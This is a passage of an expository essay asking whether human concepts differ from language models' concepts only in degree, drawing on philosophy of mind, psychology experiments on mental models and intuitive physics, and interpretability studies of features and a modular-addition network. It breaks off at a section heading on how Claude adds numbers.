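# Do human concepts differ from language models' concepts only in degree?

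## What would it mean for human and model concepts to differ only in degree?

Whether human and language model concepts differ only in degree is an open question in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. People understand most things through simplified pictures that are partly wrong, and language models also answer from an imperfect picture of whatever their text is about. Some people conclude that these pictures are the same sort of thing and differ only in how accurate they are. Opponents reply that human concepts develop from seeing, handling and feeling things, so a system without that history has something other than concepts, however fluently it writes.

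### Concepts in people and in models

A concept here is a mental or computational representation that groups different instances of something and guides inference about them. Anyone with the concept of a bird can class a sparrow with an ostrich and guess that an unfamiliar species lays eggs. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and report a long disagreement about what they are. The default position in cognitive science is that they are mental representations, states of a thinker that stand for things. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, hold that they are abilities. On this view, having the concept CAT might amount to telling cats from non-cats and drawing certain inferences about cats. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words, rather than anything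 in the brain. If concepts are abilities, a model that sorts and infers as people do already has them, whatever happens inside it. The definition above follows the representational view, so comparing human and model concepts also means comparing what happens inside people and models.

Psychologists have mostly asked what information people use when they apply a concept. An early answer was a definition (a bachelor is an unmarried man). Eleanor Rosch instead proposed prototypes, sets of typical properties, which fit the finding that people are slower to classify unusual members of a category. Later work added remembered examples, and also small theories, which help explain why children insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look like a cat. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now accept that prototypes, examples and theories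 all play a part. Philosophers have asked what makes a concept refer to the things it refers to, and the information a person stores is a poor guide to that. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, but the belief is still about arthritis.

A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text. The network's adjustable values are called weights, and *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) puts their number at billions to trillions. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct piece more probable. After training on terabytes of text this way, developers train the model further on feedback, and many current models also take images and use tools. The weights store what the network has learned. When the network processes a sentence,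 each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called the network's internal activity, and researchers look there for anything like a concept. They call a direction in this activity a "feature" if it corresponds to a recognisable property or thing, and they call an internal structure a "world model" if it mirrors the states and regularities of what the data describe.

### Approximations, and where they break

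An approximation is a representation that is wrong in detail but close enough to its target for some purpose. The purpose determines how much error is acceptable. The philosopher of science John Norton (2011) remarks in *Approximation and Idealization* that an error of 10% may be good in one context and egregious in another.

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a model that makes the model usable, such as molecules without volume. Norton distinguishes idealisation from approximation using the example of a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed after time t is gt − gkt²/2 + …, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. The first term alone, gt, approximates the real fall. It also exactly describes the same body falling through a vacuum, and that fictitious system is an idealisation. In *Puzzled by idealizations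 and understanding their functions*, Mäki (2019) calls idealisation ubiquitous in human cognition and includes *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, as an example.

A mental model is a simplified internal representation that a person uses to predict and explain how something behaves. For example, most drivers have a mental model of how their brakes work, though few could draw the hydraulics.

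Simplifications of this sort tend to fail when a case arises in which the detail they hide matters. Programmers call such a simplification a leaky abstraction. Joel Spolsky, a programmer, popularised the phrase in 2002 with a blog essay, *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example comes from the internet. Data travel by a method called IP, which may lose them, garble them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP runs on top of IP and is designed to deliver data reliably. It checks what arrives, requests replacements for whatever is missing or damaged, and puts the pieces back in order. A programmer who uses TCP can nearly always ignore the unreliable network underneath. But if the cable is cut, re-sending the data doesn't help, and if a hub is overloaded, everything becomes very slow.

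Carbon dioxide gives a version with numbers. The ideal gas law, P = nRT/V, gives the pressure P of n moles of gas at temperature T in a volume V, with R a constant. It treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation, P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V², puts both effects back, with b for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* lists a = 3.59 and b = 0.0427 for carbon dioxide, in units of litres, atmospheres and moles. For one mole at 350 K the two equations give these pressures:

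| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 2.87 atm | 2.85 atm |
| 1 litre | 28.7 atm | 26.4 atm |
| 0.1 litre | 287 atm | 142 atm |
| 0.065 litre | 442 atm | 438 atm |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, but it is better than the ideal gas law and good enough for comparison here. Measured against it, the ideal gas law is about 9% too high in 1 litre, which is harmless for many purposes, and too high by a factor of two in 0.1 litre. The law is the same in both rows, but in 0.1 litre the molecules are so crowded that their size and attraction, which the law leaves out, have a large effect.

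In the last row, at 0.065 litre, the ideal gas law comes within 1%, as it does at 10 litres, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The law ignores molecular size, which would add roughly 846 atm, and attraction between molecules, which would subtract roughly 850. So even a very good match at one point is weak evidence that a representation gets its subject right.

### Degree and kind

Darwin (1871) wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity and even reason appear in animals in an incipient, or sometimes well-developed, form. Darwin still called the difference immense, and added that the scale insect and the ant differ more in their mental powers than a human and the highest mammal do, although both insects plainly belong to one class. Someone who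 thinks that language models differ from people only in degree can likewise think that the gap is enormous.

In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) disagrees with Darwin and defines the terms more clearly. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, however many differences in degree there are as well. Adler also allows for differences in kind that are only superficial. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind, since people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but the underlying difference is only in the amount of molecular motion. A radical difference in kind could not be explained by an underlying difference in degree. This leaves room for an intermediate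 result for language models, in which they might lack something that people have but a larger network or more varied data could still supply it.

Adler's own candidate for the radical difference between humans and other animals does not clearly separate humans from language models. Adler held that other animals can only think about what they perceive, whereas a child who hears that a kindergarten is a place where children play and learn can use the word properly before ever going to one. A text-only model acquires all its words this way. But Adler added that children learn their first words through direct acquaintance with objects, and defenders of bodily grounding think a language model needs that beginning too.

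Understanding seems to come in degrees. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, starts from the commonsense idea that someone who understands a thing better sees better how its parts are related. What counts as understanding more depends on the account of understanding. If understanding consists in what a system has inside it, a model with Newton's laws understands more than one with only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. If understanding is an ability, more of it means better performance over a wider range of cases. Chen and colleagues also describe two possible further requirements, the right subjective experience and the right causal history, meaning suitable contact with the thing understood. Each of these can also come in degrees. But a system could score high on one scale and zero on another, so the fact that understanding comes in degrees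 would not settle whether human and model concepts differ *only* in degree.

The comparison also depends on which people and which machines are compared. In *Degrees of language understanding*, Anastassova proposes measuring language models against young children, who take full part in conversation by the age of four or five even though their understanding is still incomplete. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a general type of network, a particular trained model, and a model with access to tools or the internet. Something true of a network that has received only text may be false of a current system with a camera and a search engine.

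### Accuracy, mechanism and grounding

Like "degree", "difference" needs clarifying. Two concepts may differ in accuracy, if one fits the world better than the other or fits more of it. They may differ in mechanism, if two systems reach their answers by different processes. Or they may differ in grounding, which is whatever connects a word or concept to the thing it is about, such as seeing, touching or using it. Concepts can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others, and many arguments about language models go wrong by treating one kind of difference as another.

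Chen and colleagues distinguish accuracy from mechanism by imagining two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction. On a test of times that the table covers, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%, because LOOK-UP's observations include the effect of air friction. A scientist who equates understanding with test scores will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who cares about internal structure will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time and gives a sensible answer for times that nobody has measured.

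Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, reached near-human performance on a test that asks which of two statements is consistent with a short argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance. BERT and people had been about equally accurate on the original test while using quite different processes, and this difference affected their accuracy only when the questions changed.

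Grounding can vary while everything else stays fixed. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second Alex, whom the therapist has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. What it has learned fits both women equally well, and it answers by the same process in both cases, yet we are strongly inclined to say that it understands only the Alex it has met. The arthritis case is the reverse, since the patient and doctor differ a good deal in accuracy but are thinking about the same disease.

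Human and model concepts can therefore differ only in degree in one respect and in kind in another. A model might answer every question about arthritis as well as a rheumatologist does, but by a process unlike anything in the rheumatologist's head, and with no contact with the disease except through what doctors and patients have written. The model would then match the rheumatologist in accuracy but differ greatly in mechanism and grounding.

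The headings also don't all allow for degrees in the same way. Accuracy plainly comes in degrees, but mechanism often does not, since adding rows to LOOK-UP never turns it into EQUATION. Whether grounding does is contested. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system with both pictures and words plausibly understands strawberries more deeply than one with words alone, because strawberries have more ways to influence it. On that view, grounding comes in degrees. Others think there is a threshold. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle", which a model can use without ever having had the sensation. On the view they describe, understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation rather than to more words.

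### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case for a difference only in degree runs as follows.

1. People's concepts are approximations. They simplify their targets and are wrong in detail.
2. A language model has internal representations that group instances and guide inference, and these are approximations too.
3. The model's representations are about the same things as people's concepts: birds, money, arthritis.
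4. Two approximations of the same thing differ only in how closely and how widely they fit it. (*Defenders of bodily grounding dispute this premise, and some of them dispute premise 3 as well.*)
5. So human and model concepts differ only in degree.

Premise 1 is fairly uncontroversial. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about networks, and people who think models contain only statistics about words reject it. The dispute about grounding starts at premise 3. The strong objection, which Mitchell and Krakauer report, is that predicting words teaches a system the form of language but not its meaning. If so, the model's representations are not about birds or money and so cannot approximate them. Someone with a milder objection grants that a model can refer to birds, since people who had seen birds wrote its training text, but rejects premise 4. On this view, what ties a concept to its object is part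 of what the concept is, so two equally accurate concepts might still be different kinds of thing.

That reply also assumes that a representation is a concept of the human kind only if perception, action or bodily experience helped to form it. The degree side disputes this premise. Someone who denies it can accept every fact about how children learn words and treat those facts as describing one route to a concept among several.

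Premise 4 is also the easiest part of the argument to misread. If "differ" means only "differ in accuracy", the premise is close to a truism, and the conclusion is just that people and models are both imperfect to some extent. If "differ" also covers mechanism and grounding, the premise and the conclusion are both bold claims, and premises 1 and 2 don't support premise 4. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, for example, both approximate the same falling objects, but by different mechanisms.

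Mitchell and Krakauer ask three questions that correspond fairly well to these steps. The first is whether attributing understanding to language models is a category error, because it mistakes links between words for links between words and experience (premise 3). The second is whether language models build something like people's concept-based mental models, even without physical experience, and whether larger models build better ones (premise 2). The third is whether, if they don't, statistical correlation alone could produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, which would be equal accuracy by another mechanism. In 2023, when the leading examples were GPT-3 and PaLM, Mitchell and Krakauer judged that such systems lacked the conceptual understanding that people have. But they thought the field might have created new modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. This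 view, which treats human understanding as one kind among several, differs from both positions in the argument above.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published percentages cover the 327 who had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Among those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% when the hypothetical model also had images or data from sensors and actuators. On the text-only question, 61% agreed in the United States and 31% in Europe.

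The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result does not show what respondents thought of the models of 2022. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the community should. Some of the people who disagreed may therefore have been answering different questions, such as one about accuracy and another about grounding. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle. Some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn from text something that no text-only test could detect.

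## How approximate is ordinary human understanding?

Many psychology experiments support the claim that people's concepts simplify their targets and are wrong in detail. Most of these experiments concern how devices work and how objects move. Psychologists agree that people make large mistakes about both, but disagree about whether the mistakes come from a single wrong theory, a loose collection of rules of thumb, or a fairly sound model working from uncertain information. The answer affects what "approximation" can mean here. The ideal gas law is an orderly approximation, with errors that can be calculated in advance, but people's concepts may be much less orderly.

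### Mental models

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and tries out actions on it before taking them. Craik compared such models to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works like it in the ways needed to predict tides. Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* (1983) applied the idea to reasoning. Someone who hears that the spoon is left of the plate and the plate is left of the knife can picture the arrangement and see that the spoon is left of the knife, without using any rule of logic. If a description fits several arrangements, people often picture one, miss the others and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

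Neither idea requires mental models to be good. The cognitive scientist Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and video recorders, and reported in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) that their understanding of these devices was "surprisingly meager". Their mental models were incomplete and unstable. People forgot details, confused similar machines and had trouble "running" a model to see what would happen. Norman also called the models "unscientific", because people kept up habits they knew were unnecessary.

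In his calculator studies, Norman asked experienced users to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on three types of calculator. Only one type needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all of them, and pressed the button several times. One said of another key, "It doesn't hurt to hit it extra." In the middle of a problem, however, they were reluctant to press CLEAR in case it wiped too much.

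Norman thought the extra key presses were sensible because they gave people one rule that worked on every calculator, so they didn't have to remember what each machine did. Norman held that a mental model need not be technically accurate but must be functional, and an approximation has to meet much the same standard.

The evidence was informal, and some of it came from casual observation. Norman warned that a psychologist never sees a user's mental model directly and has to construct a model of it from what the user says and does. This problem affects all the experiments below.

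### Zips and bicycles

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested people's understanding of devices more systematically in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items. Next, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. The first study used only 16 people, all graduate students at Yale, but Rozenblit and Keil later varied the task and the participants.

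People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it did not seem to be just general overconfidence. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants.

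But the size of the drop is a poor measure of how little people know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people, who re-rated every item on their list, not just the one they had explained. Trying to explain a sewing machine also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood speedometers. In the second experiment, a control group only copied out a description of a room, and their ratings still fell by about half as much. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from being asked the same question twice, and some from a general loss of confidence. Meyers and colleagues leave open whether the illusion is anything more than ordinary overconfidence.

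These are all ratings of what people think they know. *The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested people's knowledge of the bicycle, an object with all its working parts in plain view. Participants added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an unfinished sketch of a bicycle. They then tried to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures. Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a real bicycle, such as a frame joining the two wheels, which would make steering impossible, or a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

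| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

People did almost as badly when they only had to choose a picture, so poor drawing doesn't explain the errors. Lack of exposure doesn't explain them either, since 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. The second group had higher error rates mostly because it had a larger share of women, who made about three times as many errors as men in both non-expert groups. Lawson suggests that men's greater experience with bicycles may explain part of the difference between men and women, but probably not all of it.

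The first group rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it, so many people with a mistaken picture of a bicycle thought they understood it moderately well. One participant remarked, "I know a bike when I see it." Most people need the concept mainly to recognise bicycles and guess what an unfamiliar one will do. Lawson took the results as evidence against strong versions of the view that concepts are like small scientific theories organised around causes. But the study covered only one object, and she called for tests with many more.

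The last row of the table shows that non-experts did about as well as experts when they could look at a bicycle. People may store few details about an object because they can usually look at it when they need to know more. The stored concept would then be a poor approximation by itself but good enough when the object is in view.

### The ball and the tube

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) documented the best-known mistakes in intuitive physics by asking university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. In one, students looked down on a curved tube and imagined a metal ball shooting out of the end. The ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of the students showed striking misconceptions about motion, including many who had taken physics courses.

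In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) report that about 36% of paths in the earlier research were curved, and 49% among people with no formal physics education. When they gave the paper task to 24 Canadian students, 62.5% got it wrong. The number of physics courses students had taken made no detectable difference, though the samples were small.

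Michael McCloskey concluded that people hold a theory of motion resembling one popular in medieval Europe. According to this impetus theory, whatever sets an object moving gives it an internal force that keeps it going and gradually fades. A ball that has been moving in a curve would have a curved impetus and keep curving for a while. If McCloskey is right, people's intuitive physics is coherent but false. It makes definite predictions, and someone who knows the theory can tell in advance which will be wrong.

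Some developmental evidence suggests that the errors come from more than a lack of knowledge. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube task to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children did worse. If people drew curves only because they hadn't learned better, the youngest children should have done worst. The pattern suggests that children acquire a wrong idea as they get older, although it doesn't show that the idea is a whole theory.

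Andrea diSessa, a physicist who studies how people learn, disagrees with McCloskey and describes intuitive physics as "knowledge in pieces". The pieces are small generalisations from everyday experience, such as that more effort produces a greater result, or that motion dies away by itself. People use whichever piece a situation brings to mind, and the pieces need not be consistent with one another.

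In one of diSessa's interviews, a student correctly explained that only gravity acts on a ball after it leaves the hand that tossed it upwards. But when the interviewer asked about the top of the toss, the student added an upward force that fades until gravity balances and then overcomes it. The question had suggested balance, and the student changed the explanation to fit. According to *The People versus Behavioral Science*, which summarises this line of research, laypeople know about force and gravity, but their explanations of how these operate in a toss differ substantially from the scientific ones and may rest on fairly simple abstractions.

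The two accounts make different predictions about consistency. Someone with a theory should make the same mistake wherever the theory applies. But Jennings and Davies describe a 1995 experiment in which people who saw the spiral as a garden hose correctly predicted that the water would come out straight, and still got the ball wrong. This is hard to explain if people have a single theory of curved motion. However, they also describe a 2001 experiment in which physicists who had to answer quickly fell back on impetus ideas, as non-physicists did.

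Studies of children have not settled the matter either. Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou reported in 2002 that most of the Greek children they questioned used one consistent idea of force. Two years later, diSessa and colleagues ran a similar study in the United States and could match far fewer children to any consistent idea.

The results seem to best fit a mixed position, in which people rely on a remembered case when they have one, such as the hose, and on something like impetus when they don't. This complicates the premise that human concepts are approximations. If people have a theory of motion, we can ask how closely it fits the world. But if they have fragments, each may work well in its own area, and there may be no overall representation of motion whose accuracy anyone could measure. The same could be true of neural networks.

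### Approximate simulation

Other researchers think people do have a good model of physics, but that the classic tasks reveal it poorly. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013) that the mind contains something like the physics software in a video game. The mind would roughly estimate where objects are, then simulate what happens next.

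In their main test, people looked at pictures of towers of blocks and judged how likely each tower was to fall. The computer model estimated the position of each block, with random errors to represent imperfect vision, then simulated the physics several times and counted how often the tower fell. Its estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.92, and a version without the random errors matched people less well. The model also explains why a stable stack of stones can look certain to collapse. The stack does collapse in most of the slightly wrong versions of the scene that a viewer might simulate.

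On this view, people use roughly the right physical laws, and most of their error comes from uncertainty about the scene. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* uses a similar idea to explain the contrast with the earlier research. When people drew the path of an object in flight, their drawings were wrong in ways that varied from person to person, but when they had to catch a ball on such a path, or release it to hit a target, their responses were consistent with accurate physics under uncertainty. The paper concludes that people use different systems of knowledge for different tasks.

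Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in 2013 that research of this kind tends to feature tasks on which the models do well, and to change the models' assumptions from one task to the next. They have also argued that people often reason about objects without simulating anything. For example, nobody needs to work out a marble's path to know that it will still be in its sealed jar after a bumpy car ride.

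Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported a more specific problem in *Broken Physics* (2020). People watched videos of physical scenes and estimated the probability either of one event or of that event together with another. They consistently gave the combination a higher probability than the single event. This couldn't happen if people estimated probabilities by running a set of simulations and counting the outcomes, because two events can't occur together in more runs than either one occurs in. Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people may simulate only some of the objects in a scene, and that a question about an extra event can bring an extra object into the simulation. Their explanation keeps the idea that people simulate, but it implies that people don't have one stable model of the whole scene.

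### Models built on demand

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) addresses a limitation of models such as the block-tower simulator, which can only reason about the variables their designers put in. Someone predicting a basketball game may suddenly have to consider that the star player is out, and then the weather or the traffic. The paper proposes that people build a small mental model for each new problem, including only what seems relevant, and reason coherently within it.

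In their notation, an ideal reasoner would calculate P(A | τ, K), the probability of an answer A given the problem τ and everything the reasoner knows, K. This usually takes far too much computation, so an actual reasoner selects a small part of K, builds a temporary model M from it, and calculates P(A | M), which should be close to the ideal probability if the selection was good.

They built a computer version to test the idea. A language model translates the question into code, suggests relevant background knowledge (such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster) and writes a short program that specifies how the variables depend on one another. A standard probability algorithm then calculates the answer. The researchers compared its answers with people's judgements about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the hardest of three experiments, the stories contained new considerations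 that other people had made up. In all three, the system matched people's judgements better than the language model alone did, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

Wong and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The tests covered only sports, and matching people's answers doesn't show that people reach them by writing anything like a program. But the proposal is a plausible way to reconcile the coherence that Battaglia's group found with the inconsistency that diSessa found. A person might build one small model for a ball in a tube and another for water in a hose. Each would be internally consistent, but nothing would make the person compare the two.

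It would also make human approximations more temporary than the term "mental model" suggests. People would typically go wrong by leaving a relevant variable out of the model, even when they reasoned well about the variables in it. Leaky abstractions fail in the same way, but here the abstraction may have existed for only a few seconds.

### Doing and explaining

People who draw a bicycle with a chain around both wheels can still ride a bicycle. Lawson points out that a rider needs to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down moves the bicycle, but not how the chain turns the back wheel. Tests of drawing and explanation may therefore understate what people understand.

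People who are asked how well they understand something may answer a different question from the one intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press and has no interest in short-range radio waves. Similarly, someone who claims to understand zips well may mean that they can use one, in which case the claim is true.

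Jennings and Davies directly compared explanation with action. Besides the students who drew the ball's path on paper, 23 looked at a real spiral tube and chose from six drawn paths, and 22 tried to catch a real ball as it came out. Those who tried to catch the ball were the most accurate, while those who looked at the real tube and chose a path were the least accurate, even worse than the students who had only a diagram.

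That experiment has weaknesses. The researchers scored a reach as correct if the hand came within an inch of the ball's true path, which, as they acknowledge, is a different standard from judging whether a drawn line is curved. They also told participants to move the hand in a straight line away from the body, which limited where it could end up. And people don't always show a better grasp of physics when they act. In a 1983 experiment by McCloskey and Kohl, people had to push a puck through a C-shaped path, which was possible only if it travelled straight, and 25% still showed signs of expecting it to curve.

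Even when people act successfully, it's hard to say how much they understand. Jennings and Davies describe how a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball seems to move in a straight line at a constant speed. This is much simpler than estimating the ball's speed and angle and calculating where it will land. In virtual reality, outfielders can even catch balls whose paths defy physics, which no accurate model of projectiles would predict. So a bad drawing may hide real competence, but that competence may consist of a good rule for moving, without any knowledge of mechanics. Defenders of bodily grounding and their opponents disagree about whether such skills belong to the *concept* of a ball or a bicycle.

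The experiments also provide little evidence about concepts outside mechanics and motion. Someone who knows that an even number is a whole number divisible by two has an exact and complete concept of even numbers. Rozenblit and Keil's results for capitals and recipes show only that people are better at judging how much they know about these subjects, not that they know them well. The claim that people's concepts are approximations is therefore well supported for everyday causal knowledge, but should probably not be extended to every concept.

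### Elms and beeches

People know so little about some of the things they have concepts of that even "approximation" seems too strong a word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, roughly that of a large deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong.

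Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people use the word "gold", but only some can reliably distinguish gold from other yellow metals. Everyone else can talk about gold because they belong to a community that includes these experts and are willing to be corrected by them. What the word refers to also depends on the metal itself, not just on what anyone believes about it. Similarly, a person who knows almost nothing about elms can wonder whether they grow in Spain, ask a botanist and understand the answer.

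John Searle objected that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech were not the same, because Putnam knew that elms are not beeches. He did know that, but it doesn't help much, because someone can know that two kinds of tree are different without knowing which is which. A defender of Searle could add that Putnam also thought of elms as the trees that experts call "elms", but the experts would still have most of the knowledge needed to identify the trees.

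People seem to rely on others for explanations in much the same way. According to *Running on Empty?*, children and adults have very poor knowledge of mechanisms, but they sense broader causal patterns and have strategies for finding experts and judging their explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this reliance can contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth, since people may believe they know something when they could merely look it up or ask an AI.

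The elm case is a problem for the idea that concepts differ only in how accurate they are. What Putnam knew about elms was equally true of beeches, so accuracy cannot have made his concept a concept of elms rather than beeches. Something else did, whether the trees, the experts or the history of the word's use, and an account of human concepts that mentions only accuracy omits it.

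## What do a language model's approximations look like inside?

Psychologists have to infer people's mental models from drawings, ratings and explanations. Researchers can examine a language model's answers in the same way, but they can also record its internal activity, change part of that activity and see how the answers change. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, have found structures that serve some of the functions of concepts. They have also found that a network often has several ways of doing the same task, some good and some crude, and uses them all at once.

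The clearest results come from small networks that researchers built for one purpose, such as playing a board game. The evidence about general language models is patchier, and most of it concerns models from 2024 or earlier.

### Features

A language model's training data refers to the Golden Gate Bridge through many descriptions, in many languages and sometimes in photographs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* why training would lead the model to connect these references. Text about the bridge tends to continue in similar ways however the writer refers to it, so the model predicts better if every reference produces a common internal signal. By the same logic, the model would not learn a distinction that makes no difference to its predictions.

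That signal is a feature. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand numbers, which specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Each feature has a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along it, the more active the feature is. A layer seems to need many more features than it has units. According to a hypothesis called superposition, it fits them in by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, but this does little harm because few features matter in any one passage. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that could be wrong.

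If features overlap like this, researchers can't find them by looking at one unit at a time. Many use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. They record a layer's activity on many texts, then train the second network to convert each recording into a much longer list of numbers and to reconstruct the recording from that list. A penalty forces the network to leave nearly every number in the list at zero. To reconstruct the activity from so few numbers, it has to use each one for something that recurs. Researchers then collect the texts that make a given number highest and work out what those texts have in common.

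In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a general language model, and identified millions of features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It responded most strongly to that bridge and only weakly to similar ones, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

A feature could pass both checks without affecting the model's answers, so Templeton's team also held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, a technique called steering. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model said it had none. The steered model said, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour and sweeping cables.

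Steering shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, since ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. Sparse autoencoders may also split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents, and researchers can misjudge what a feature responds to. Even so, the bridge feature groups different instances of the same thing and affects what the model writes, which is much of what a concept does.

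### From concepts to rules

Beckmann and Queloz count such features as conceptual understanding, the lowest of three levels. At the next level, state-of-the-world understanding, the network connects features the way the things they represent are connected. At the highest level, principled understanding, it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

A language model connects features in two steps. Suppose the word "bridge" follows "Golden Gate". First, an attention layer, one part of the network, brings information from the earlier words to the position of "bridge", which activates the feature for that specific bridge. The next part, a multilayer perceptron, then activates the features that its weights associate with the bridge, such as San Francisco, 1937 and the engineer Joseph Strauss. This example is idealised, but interventions on real models confirm that multilayer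 perceptrons do most of this recall.

The best example of a rule comes from a very small network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with just one layer to do addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network received only examples. It soon got all of them right but did badly on other sums, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums outside its training examples rose to nearly 100%.

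Nanda's team examined the weights and found that the network was adding by rotation. It represents a number a by the angle 2πa/113, one of 113 equally spaced positions on a circle, and combines the angles for a and b with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, the network needs no separate step to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

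One circle is not precise enough, because the cosine is nearly flat around its maximum. For 55 + 71, the wrong answers 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. On a circle that turns twice as fast, 12 and 14 would score only 0.994. On that circle 69 would also score 0.998, but it scores almost −1 on the slower circle, so its total is low.

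The researchers disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the rule had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the memorised answers faded. They faded because the training penalised large weights, which favoured one compact rule over thousands of stored answers. Freeborn (2026) adds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network trained without this penalty keeps memorising indefinitely.

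Nanda's network complicates the contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two imaginary programs for falling objects. Many small changes to the same weights turned something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. In Adler's terms, the difference between them looks like a superficial difference in kind, explained by an underlying difference in degree.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

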